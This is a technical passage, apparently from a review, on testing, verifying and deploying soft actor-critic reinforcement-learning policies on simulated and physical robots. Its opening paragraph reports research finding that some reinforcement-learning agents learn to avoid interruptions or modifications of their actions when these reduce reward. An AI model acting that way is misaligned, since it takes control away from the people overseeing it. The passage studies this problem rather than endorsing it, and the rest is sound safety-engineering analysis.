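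Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the wider problem of learning when something changes the agent's actions before they take effect. They found that some common algorithms ignore the changes completely, while others learn, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward. They concluded that developers can prevent an agent from learning to get around interruptions by choosing the right algorithm.

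However, ignoring interruptions is not always desirable. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward correctly describes the task. Suppose a person stops the balancing robot because it is about to roll over a cable, and the reward doesn't account for cables. A safely interruptible learner will head for the cable again next time. To change its behaviour, the engineer has to include cable damage in the reward or cost function, or use the person's correction as an example of what the robot should have done.

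## Testing and verifying a policy before deployment

A safety filter can miss a danger and an operator can react too late, so engineers still need to estimate how often the whole controller fails. They can count failures in trials, search for them in simulation, or try to prove that there are none. The test has to use the same action rule, filter and network weights as the deployed controller, since one more training update can turn a stable policy into one that falls.

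### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the balancing robot completes $n$ independent trials without a fall. If its true probability of falling is $p$ per trial, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred trials without a fall support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, and supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. A single fall in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. If each trial lasts 20 seconds, 30,000 trials take about a week of continuous balancing. A policy that fails once in 10,000 trials would still fall about once every 56 hours of operation.

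The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If the robot always falls on a wet floor, and 0.5 per cent of trials have one, there is a 22 per cent chance that 300 trials include no wet floor. If the robot then works in a kitchen where the floor is wet a fifth of the time, it will fall in a fifth of its runs. The trials also have to be independent. In a deterministic simulator, 300 runs from the same starting state count as only one trial.

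Choosing among many policies also weakens the test result. A policy that falls in 1 per cent of trials has a 4.9 per cent chance of completing 300 without a fall. If an engineer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one completes all 300 without a fall is 63 per cent. The selected policy therefore needs new trials, as does the best of several checkpoints.

In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) ran this kind of test on 25 policies from a public collection, trained with seven algorithms on four simulated robots. For a policy to pass, the test had to establish with 99 per cent confidence that it reached an unsafe state, such as a fall, in at most 1 per cent of runs. Only six policies passed. The SAC policies failed on all four robots, while the TD3 policies passed on two.

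A failed check shows only that at least one run went wrong. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs takes at least 459 runs without a failure, but Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 for their own certified policies. A policy that falls once in 1,000 runs on average has a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once in a test of 1,000 runs. The SAC policies may therefore have had failure rates below 1 per cent. Because the test covered only one policy per robot, it is also weak evidence of how SAC policies perform in general.

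### Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Most random trials test easy conditions. If a robot falls only when someone pushes it while one wheel is on a cable and the battery is low, a fall might happen in 1 trial in 100,000. An engineer would need about 300,000 random trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall.

An optimiser can find such a case sooner if it has a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the largest lean. If changing the timing of the push raises the largest lean from 9 to 13 degrees, the optimiser shifts the timing further the same way. This search is called *falsification*. For example, *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses an optimiser to choose the input signals for a levitating magnet controlled by a neural network.

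*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning agent to search for failures. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied it to a ship's collision-avoidance system in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. The agent steered two other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. Its reward favoured collisions and penalised abrupt changes of course to keep the encounters plausible. The agent needed no access to the tested system's internals, so the same method could test a SAC policy.

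Sitorus and colleagues trained SAC, PPO, and PPO with a memory of earlier observations for 10 million steps each on 100 traffic situations. They added the memory because the simulator hides part of its state from the agent. SAC caused a collision in 54 of the situations, PPO in 58, and PPO with memory in 68. SAC made about 40 times as many gradient updates as PPO.

The agent deliberately creates dangerous traffic, so its yield of 68 per cent is not a collision rate. To estimate the real rate, an engineer has to weight each failure by how likely its conditions are in real traffic. If the search produces a certain encounter 1,000 times as often as real traffic does, each collision there counts as a thousandth of a collision. A policy may be unsafe even if a search finds no failures, because the search can miss them. The SAC agent missed at least 14 situations in which the PPO agent with memory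 had caused a collision.

### Training until the failures stop

Curcio and colleagues use the failures they find as training data. Their algorithm, SMC-ES, trains a policy with an evolution strategy on a small set of scenarios, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. It tries to avoid every safety violation and to raise the lowest return. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set, and trains again. When a test finds no failures, the policy comes with a certificate:

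$$\Pr\left(\text{safety violation or return below } \beta\right) \le 1\%, \quad\text{with 99 per cent confidence}$$

where $\beta$ is the guaranteed return. The results compare with SAC as follows:

| Robot | Guaranteed return, SMC-ES | Average return, SAC | Computing time, SMC-ES (one processor core) | Computing time, SAC (one graphics card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 6,555 to 9,335 | 10,911 hours | 9 hours |
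| Ant | 6,505 | 4,615 to 6,427 | 5,754 hours | 8 hours |
| Two-legged walker | 6,482 | 5,681 to 6,200 | 3,205 hours | 8 hours |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 2,483 to 3,167 | 2,891 hours | 8 hours |

The SAC returns come from earlier publications, which report different values. SMC-ES's guaranteed returns are higher than SAC's, even though they are near-worst cases and SAC's are averages. But SMC-ES needs far more computation, and it took only 7 to 17 hours because it ran on up to 1,000 cores.

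Curcio and colleagues claim that their humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. The certificate is weaker than that claim because it allows failures in up to 1 per cent of scenarios. At that rate, a balancing robot with 20-second trials could fall every 33 minutes on average. Repeated testing gives a bad policy several chances to pass, but this is a minor problem here because a policy that fails in 1 per cent of scenarios has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 scenarios without a failure.

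### Disturbed sensors, changed machines and delays

The robustness theorem for maximum-entropy learning doesn't put a bound on how often a robot falls, so engineers have to measure the effect of disturbances directly. The size of a disturbance doesn't reliably predict its effect. In the DR-SAC tests, for example, a 30 per cent loss of engine power almost disabled ordinary SAC, but a 50 per cent change in a joint's damping did not.

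Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, tested SAC with a Lagrange multiplier under noise. They added random errors of typically 5 per cent to the sensor readings and 1 per cent of the motor's range to the commands. For each task and method, they trained five network sizes and counted how many passed the same 1 per cent safety check. Some policies added their output to that of a conventional linear controller:

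| Task | SAC | SAC plus linear controller | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy plus linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 50 commands per second | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cart-pole, 100 commands per second | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 50 commands per second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Quadrotor, 100 commands per second | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

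On the cart-pole at 50 commands per second, the lowest return in the check averaged 7 for SAC and 462 for the evolution strategy. Noise may not be the main cause of this gap, because the networks were small and SAC had much less computing time than the evolution strategy. The largest networks had two layers of 32 units, compared with 256 units per layer in the usual SAC actor. The results are strong evidence only against using SAC with very small networks.

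A certificate also depends on how closely the simulator matches the real system. The one SAC policy that passed without a linear controller was severely unstable on a real cart-pole. Policies trained by the evolution strategy with a linear controller passed every quadrotor check, but the ones Cao and colleagues chose for the real quadrotor crashed at both command rates. The evolution strategy without the linear controller completed the flight. Cao and colleagues attribute the crashes to differences between the real quadrotor and the model used to design the linear controller.

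Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, also propose judging a policy before deployment by the size of its verified region, the region of starting states in which it passes the check. They find this region by gradually enlarging it. The quadrotor results are evidence against relying on this measure, because the kind of policy that crashed had the larger verified region on average.

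A test can also miss important errors because of the kind of noise it uses. Cao and colleagues multiplied each reading by a random factor close to 1. A 5 per cent error is half a degree at a lean of 10 degrees, but almost nothing near upright. The errors also average zero, so the test doesn't cover a sensor that always reads 1 degree too high. Curcio and colleagues used the same kind of noise at 1 per cent. Even for policies trained with this noise, the guaranteed returns on the four robots above were 10 to 27 per cent lower than without it.

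Delays are dangerous because the state changes before the command takes effect. Suppose the balancing robot's lean doubles every tenth of a second when no torque acts on it. If the controller reads a lean of 12 degrees and its torque arrives 20 milliseconds later, the lean is already 13.8 degrees. After 80 milliseconds, it is 20.9 degrees and the robot has passed its tipping limit. A test should increase the delay step by step until the robot fails, to measure how much margin remains.

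### Bounding a network's output

*Formal verification* tries to prove a property for every state in a range, without sampling. The first step is to bound the network's output. Suppose a network has two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,x)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x-1)$, and outputs $h_1-h_2$. If the input $x$ lies between 1 and 3, then $h_1$ lies between 1 and 3 and $h_2$ between 0 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives bounds of -1 and 3 on the output, although the true output is always 1. The bounds are correct but too wide, because the calculation ignores that both units depend on the same $x$.

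Better methods write the bounds on each unit as linear functions of the input, so that the two $x$ terms cancel. The resulting bounds are exact in this example, but if a unit switches on somewhere within the range, its output bends there and straight lines can only enclose it approximately. *Branch and bound* then splits the problem into smaller cases. In the example, splitting the input range at 2 narrows even the simple bounds to between 0 and 2.

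*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of a contest for tools that verify neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The contest also included image classifiers much larger than a typical control policy. However, it mainly concerns networks in isolation. A proof that the torque stays between 0.3 and 0.5 for some range of leans doesn't show that the robot stays upright.

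### Following the machine through time

To prove that a controller is safe for every state in a starting set, a tool has to pass that set through the network, use the resulting torques to compute the next set of states, and repeat this for every time step. If no set contains an unsafe state, the proof holds, provided the equations of motion are correct.

Errors can grow quickly in this loop. Suppose the lean would grow by a factor of 1.1 per step without control, and the motor reduces it by 0.3 times its current value, so the lean shrinks to 0.8 times its value each step. If a tool treats the torque as independent of the lean, a starting range of -1 to 1 degree becomes -1.4 to 1.4 after one step. After nine steps, the calculated range reaches 20.7 degrees, past the tipping limit, while the true lean is at most 0.13 degrees.

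Modern tools track how the torque depends on the state, but they approximate the network at every step, so the next step starts from a slightly enlarged set. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes reduces this error. But halving the range of each of 12 state variables gives 4,096 boxes, and a humanoid with 29 joints, each with an angle and a speed, would need about $3\times10^{17}$ boxes.

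Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 such problems. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. Three of the tools took the following times on a selection of the problems:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
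| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | not proved | no result | not proved |

CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes, while JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Training can make a policy much easier to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the robust one was easier because it was trained on sets of states instead of single points.

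The docking controller is the most relevant to SAC because it was trained with reinforcement learning and has two hidden layers of 256 units, like the usual SAC actor. The spacecraft has only four state variables and its simulations looked stable, but the set CORA calculated grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target. Most tools also struggled to verify a cart-pole that receives 50 commands per second, probably because the network and the machine interact so often. CORA verified it only after the starting ranges were shrunk to 40 per cent of their width.

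Small modelling choices can change the result of verification. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its specification when it updated the torque every 0.05 seconds, but the fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation. The proofs also assume a deterministic controller, such as SAC's mean action. A controller that samples from a squashed Gaussian can output any torque within the limits, so a worst-case proof would have to allow for all of them.

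SMC-ES only has to run simulations, so it could certify a humanoid, which is far beyond the problems in the closed-loop competition. However, its guarantee allows a small share of failures and doesn't show where they are. A formal proof rules out all failures from its starting set, but so far it works only for small systems and short periods.

### Estimating a new policy from old records

Where trials are too dangerous and there is no good simulator, *off-policy evaluation* estimates the return of a new policy $\pi$ from records of another policy $\mu$. The most direct method multiplies the return of each of $N$ recorded episodes by the importance weights of its actions:

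$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}\right) R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$. The estimate is correct on average if the old policy could have taken any action the new one might take, and if the old policy's action probabilities are known. As with multi-step targets, though, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate.

Suppose both policies draw the balancing robot's torque from Gaussians of the same width, with means half a standard deviation apart. For an episode of 10 steps, 1,000 records are about as informative as 82 episodes from the new policy. For 20 steps they are equivalent to about seven episodes, and for 50 steps, or one second of balancing, to far less than one. If the means are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the records are equivalent to about 600 episodes at 50 steps, but still to less than one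 for a full 20-second trial. The method also can't be applied directly to a controller that runs SAC's mean action, because a deterministic policy has no density to put in the numerator.

Another method, *fitted Q evaluation*, trains a critic on the records while keeping the new policy fixed. Its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\,Q'(s',\pi(s'))$$

where $Q'$ is an earlier copy of the critic. The critic's average value over the starting states then estimates the new policy's return. This avoids the long product of weights but brings back extrapolation error for torques that are missing from the records. No fall will correct the critic here, because the purpose of off-policy evaluation is to avoid having to try those torques.

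*Doubly robust* methods combine the two approaches. For a single decision, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \hat Q(s,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\left(r-\hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $\hat Q(s,\pi)$ is the critic's average value for the new policy's actions. The second term uses the recorded reward to correct the critic. The estimate is right on average if either the critic or the action probabilities are right, as long as the old policy sometimes took the new policy's actions. If it never did, the recorded actions have weights close to zero, so the correction vanishes and only the critic's guess remains.

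All three methods therefore work best for a policy that differs little from the old one, such as an offline policy trained to stay close to its data. Rare failures are harder to estimate than average return, even for such a policy. If the records contain no falls, an estimate of how often the new policy falls depends entirely on assumptions about unrecorded states and torques.

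## What SAC has done on real machines

Simulated tests and previously recorded data can only predict how a policy will behave on hardware. SAC has run on physical robots since 2018, sometimes learning on the robot itself and sometimes in a simulator first. Reports of these trials usually include how long training took and whether the robot learned its task, but they give less detail about how often it fell, what broke, or how often a person had to step in.

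### The 2018 trials

Haarnoja and colleagues trained SAC on the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, without any simulation. The policy set how far each leg should swing and extend, and a conventional controller moved the motors to those positions. Because of delays and ground contacts, one sensor reading wasn't enough to predict what would happen next, so the state also included the last five observations and actions.

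The reward favoured forward speed and penalised jerky commands. The researchers also had to penalise pitching too far and stretching the front legs under the body, the most common failures that required a manual reset.

The Minitaur learned to walk in 160,000 steps, or about two hours, over roughly 400 episodes of at most 500 steps. A person had to reset it whenever it fell or drifted too far from its starting position. Haarnoja and colleagues' account of the 2018 trial doesn't give the number of falls, but the average episode lasted about 400 steps, so at least 80 episodes must have ended early. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), three of whom had worked on the trial, put the number of manual interventions at over a hundred in one passage of *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* and in the hundreds in another.

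The robot trained only on flat ground, but it could walk up and down a slope, push through a pile of wooden blocks and step down stairs. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this to the entropy bonus. However, they don't report how many attempts the robot made, and they didn't try the same obstacles with a policy trained without the bonus.

*Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a companion paper, measured resistance to pushes, but only in simulation. The best PPO policy from 1,000 training runs withstood up to 130 newtons, and SAC withstood significantly more. The paper suggests that entropy may be the reason, but SAC and PPO differ in many other ways.

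In the second hardware trial, a hand with three fingers and nine joints learned to turn a valve until its coloured part pointed to the right. The policy had to find the valve's position from camera images. Learning took 300,000 steps, or 20 hours including resets and network training. When the policy received the valve's position directly, learning took 3 hours, compared with 7.4 hours for PPO in earlier work on the same task.

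A small motor turned the valve to a random position before each episode, so nobody had to reset it. The robot hand was fixed in place and couldn't fall. These conditions make 20 hours of trial and error much easier to arrange than on a walking robot, but the fingers and motors still wear. The description of the trial doesn't report any measure of wear or damage.

### Fewer interventions on the same robot

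Ha and colleagues wanted the Minitaur to train without a person beside it, so they first had to keep it inside its training area. They trained separate policies for walking forwards and backwards, and at the start of each episode the program chose the one that would take the robot towards the centre. Even a half-trained policy usually moved it a little in the right direction.

If the robot still came too close to the edge, the program ended the episode early. Ha and colleagues didn't treat this early ending as a fall when they computed the critic's target. Doing so would have left all later reward out of the target, and the critic would have learned that walking near the edge is almost as bad as falling.

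To reduce falls, they added a safety constraint with a Lagrange multiplier. The safety signal was the smaller of two margins:

$$f = \min\left(15^\circ - |\text{pitch}|,\; 30^\circ - |\text{roll}|\right)$$

The constraint required the expected value of $f$ to be at least zero. This discourages large tilts but doesn't forbid them. If the robot doesn't roll, $f$ is -25 for a step with a pitch of 40 degrees, and two level steps, at 15 each, are enough to bring the average above zero.

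On flat ground, two of three training runs needed no human intervention. The third needed two manual resets because the robot got stuck in a corner. Each run trained both policies in about 1.5 hours, with about 60,000 steps per policy.

The robot may still have fallen despite needing zero interventions, because it had a hand-designed controller for standing up again. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation, with five random seeds. Their method learned to walk with about 40 falls, compared with over 100 for SAC without the constraint. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight on a real robot would take several training runs, and the robot would fall during each one.

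They also trained the robot on a soft mattress and on doormats with crevices that caught its feet. Learning took 5.5 hours on the mattress and 4.5 hours on the doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets, which they attribute largely to the smaller training areas. They note that a policy trained on flat ground can't walk on either surface. The robustness seen in 2018 therefore had limits, even on the same type of robot.

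Ha and colleagues also smoothed the motor commands with a low-pass filter to reduce wear from random exploration, but they don't report how much wear remained.

### Manipulation with human corrections

A robot arm can break the parts it handles, and random exploration may never find the right way to assemble them. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person guides the learning. Training starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and can take over with a hand-held controller. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves.

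The learning algorithm is closely related to SAC, with a replay buffer and an actor whose entropy bonus is adjusted automatically. As printed, however, the critic's target has no entropy term, so the policy gets no bonus for acting randomly in later steps. Half of each batch comes from a buffer of demonstrations and corrections, and half from a buffer of the robot's own experience and the same corrections.

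During an intervention, the operator's action replaces the policy's, and both buffers store the intervention data. If the policy pushes a memory card at the wrong angle and the operator straightens the card, the critic can learn that straightening worked, without crediting the bad push for the success.

Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long interventions that complete the task, because these make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable. They recommend making brief, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore.

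For tasks that involve contact, a lower-level controller also limits how hard the arm can push, independently of the critic. It acts like a spring between the arm and its target position, and the system restricts how far away that target can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target at most 1 centimetre away, for example, the spring would push with at most 10 newtons, even if the policy made a mistake.

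HIL-SERL reached a 100 per cent success rate on all 12 separately trained tasks, including inserting computer parts, fitting a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan. Imitation learning with the same amount of human data averaged 49.7 per cent. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, but fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Imitation learning succeeded in only 2 per cent of attempts on that task.

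The robots also assembled a complete shelf by running three policies in sequence, and succeeded in all ten trials. At 95 per cent confidence, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Each policy also had two attempts, so a trial could count as a success even if a first attempt failed.

A computer started normally after the robot had assembled its motherboard, and Luo and colleagues conclude that training hadn't damaged the delicate components. This is the best evidence about damage, but it doesn't show how close the robot came to breaking something or how often the operator prevented damage.

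HIL-SERL has since become a baseline for other methods. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five tasks using a different robot arm, and measures both success and human intervention. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two further methods, ConRFT and HAPO, that use human guidance to refine large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It criticises work in this area for using reinforcement learning for the entire task and for not explicitly addressing changes in what the camera sees. A policy that succeeds every time on one workbench could therefore fail under different lighting.

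### Domain randomization

Training in a simulator avoids most of this supervision, but the policy then has to cope with the differences between the simulator and the robot. *Domain randomization* varies the simulator during training so that the real robot resembles one of many versions the policy has already met. If $\xi$ stands for properties such as mass, friction and delay, the aim becomes

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

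where $P$ is the range of conditions the designer chooses. SAC adds its entropy bonus as usual. For the balancing robot, the designer might vary the battery's weight by 20 per cent, the floor's friction by half and the motor delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds.

This objective is still an average, so it hardly penalises a policy that fails only when a heavy battery, a slippery floor and a long delay occur together. If the real robot operates under all three conditions, it will fall every time. DR-SAC's worst-case objective would give this combination more weight, provided the permitted set includes it.

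The policy also has to act without $\xi$ as an input. The same torque at the same lean can have different results with different batteries. One solution is to give the policy a short history, from which it can infer how the machine responds. Kim and colleagues do this on a humanoid, with a network that estimates the robot's speed and other hidden properties from recent sensor readings. During training, their critic also receives the true speed, the foot contacts and a map of the ground. The robot doesn't need this information in operation because it runs only the actor.

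### FastSAC and the limits on joint commands

Seo and colleagues used FastSAC to train walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one graphics card. They varied mass, friction, control gains and delay, and pushed the simulated robots every 5 to 10 seconds. When the pushes came every 1 to 3 seconds instead, FastSAC still learned quickly, while PPO struggled.

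A practical difficulty was choosing the range of joint targets the policy could command. SAC's tanh function keeps actions between -1 and 1, and the designer has to choose how to scale them for each joint. On these robots, the action sets a target angle, and a lower-level controller applies a torque roughly proportional to the joint's distance from that target. With the knee gain that Kim and colleagues list for the G1, a target 0.1 radians away produces about 10 newton metres. The joint can't produce enough torque if the range of targets is too narrow, but earlier work had found that training often becomes unstable if there is no limit at all.

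Seo and colleagues set each range from the distance between the joint's default position and its mechanical limit. A joint with a default angle of 0.4 radians and a limit of 1.4 radians would get a bound of 1.0. This greatly reduced the need to tune the ranges by hand, but once they had stabilised the rest of the algorithm, training also worked without any bounds. The bounds don't prevent falls, because a robot can tip over with every joint inside its limits.

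The researchers then ran FastSAC policies on a physical G1, which danced for more than two minutes, lifted a box and pushed an object. They show these hardware tests in pictures and videos but don't report the number of attempts, falls or damaged parts. Their comparison with PPO uses scores from simulation.

### FlashSAC on stairs

Kim and colleagues tested FlashSAC, whose critic has limits on its weights, features and values, on a G1 with 29 joints. The robot had no camera or other way to see the ground. It trained in simulation on stairs, uneven grids, waves and pits that became harder as it improved, and the policy then ran on the real robot without further training. The times needed to reach similar performance were:

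| Task on the real robot | FlashSAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Walking on flat ground | about 20 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Climbing stairs | about 4 hours | nearly 20 hours |

These times are for training in simulation, so the advantage over PPO is faster development rather than less risk to the robot. A developer can correct the simulator and retrain several times a day. Kim and colleagues describe the real stairs as unseen during training. The steps were 60 centimetres deep, compared with 32 in training, but they were 15 centimetres high, well within the training range of 0 to 23. The test shows that the policy could handle deeper steps than it had trained on, but it did not include higher ones.

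The algorithm may not be the only reason for the difference in training time. The main text says that both methods used identical reward coefficients, but the appendix lists different ones and says that each method needed its own weights for stable operation on the real robot. Some of the differences directly affect how cautiously the robot moves:

| Reward term | Weight for FlashSAC | Weight for PPO |
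|---|---|---|
| Change in command between steps | -0.5 | -0.01 |
| Tilt of the robot's base | -5 | -1 |
| Contact with body parts other than the feet | -5 | -1 |
| Ending an episode early, for example by falling | none | -200 |
| Staying up, per step | 1 | none |

FlashSAC was trained with a penalty for abrupt commands 50 times as large as PPO's, so a smoother gait could come from the reward as much as from the learning method. Separating the two effects would require training each method with both sets of reward weights.

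Kim and colleagues conclude that FlashSAC maintained "stable and safe behaviors". They describe successful walking and stair climbing but don't give the number of hardware trials or falls for either method. They also found that training beyond the fifth of ten difficulty levels was hard when the robot couldn't see the ground, and that it led to aggressive movements. This suggests that training at a higher level doesn't always produce a safer gait.

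### Cars, racing and commercial use

Wurman and colleagues (2022) used a variant of SAC to train Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races cars in a video game. Their result shows that this kind of learning can work for fast driving, but a crash in the game doesn't injure anyone or damage a real car.

Tatari cites a demonstration of related methods on a real vehicle but tested SAC only on a simplified simulation of a car at 15 metres per second. The study reports failures more fully than the humanoid trials do. Tatari trained five policies and tested each from 25 starting positions. SAC's average steering error was about 36 per cent lower than a conventional model-based controller's. But in three of the 125 runs, the car strayed more than a metre from its path under SAC, which never happened under the conventional controller.

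All three failures started at the extreme corners of the training range, where SAC had almost no training examples, and they came from two of the five policies. Someone who tested only one of the other three would have seen no failures. Tatari also left the failed runs out of the average error, so it doesn't reflect them.

SAC has also been tried commercially outside robotics, when Wu and colleagues tested CAL in an advertising system, but they measured only financial harm.

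### What "stable" means in these papers

Researchers use the word "stable" for several properties. When Haarnoja and colleagues call SAC stable, they mean that training runs with different random seeds reach similar performance. Kim and colleagues use the word for a critic whose weights and gradients don't grow out of control, and for a robot that walks without falling. The first two properties make it easier to train a good policy, but they don't measure how often that policy falls.

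In control engineering, a stable controller brings the machine back after any small enough disturbance. A walking robot, for example, should return to its normal gait after a push. Engineers can test this by pushing harder until the robot falls, and repeating the test at different points in its stride. The companion paper on the Minitaur comes closest to this test, but its pushes were simulated. The physical robots showed some robustness by crossing slopes, blocks and stairs, which a policy with no ability to recover could hardly have done. But without the number of attempts, it is unclear whether these crossings succeed nearly always or only sometimes.

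A long demonstration is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A humanoid that falls at random, once every 40 seconds on average, would still complete a two-minute dance in about 5 per cent of attempts, so a team that filmed 20 attempts would expect about one complete dance. Nothing suggests that Seo and colleagues selected their video this way, but the video alone can't rule it out. Ten hours of walking without a fall would support the much stronger claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that on similar ground the robot falls at most about once every 3.3 hours on average.
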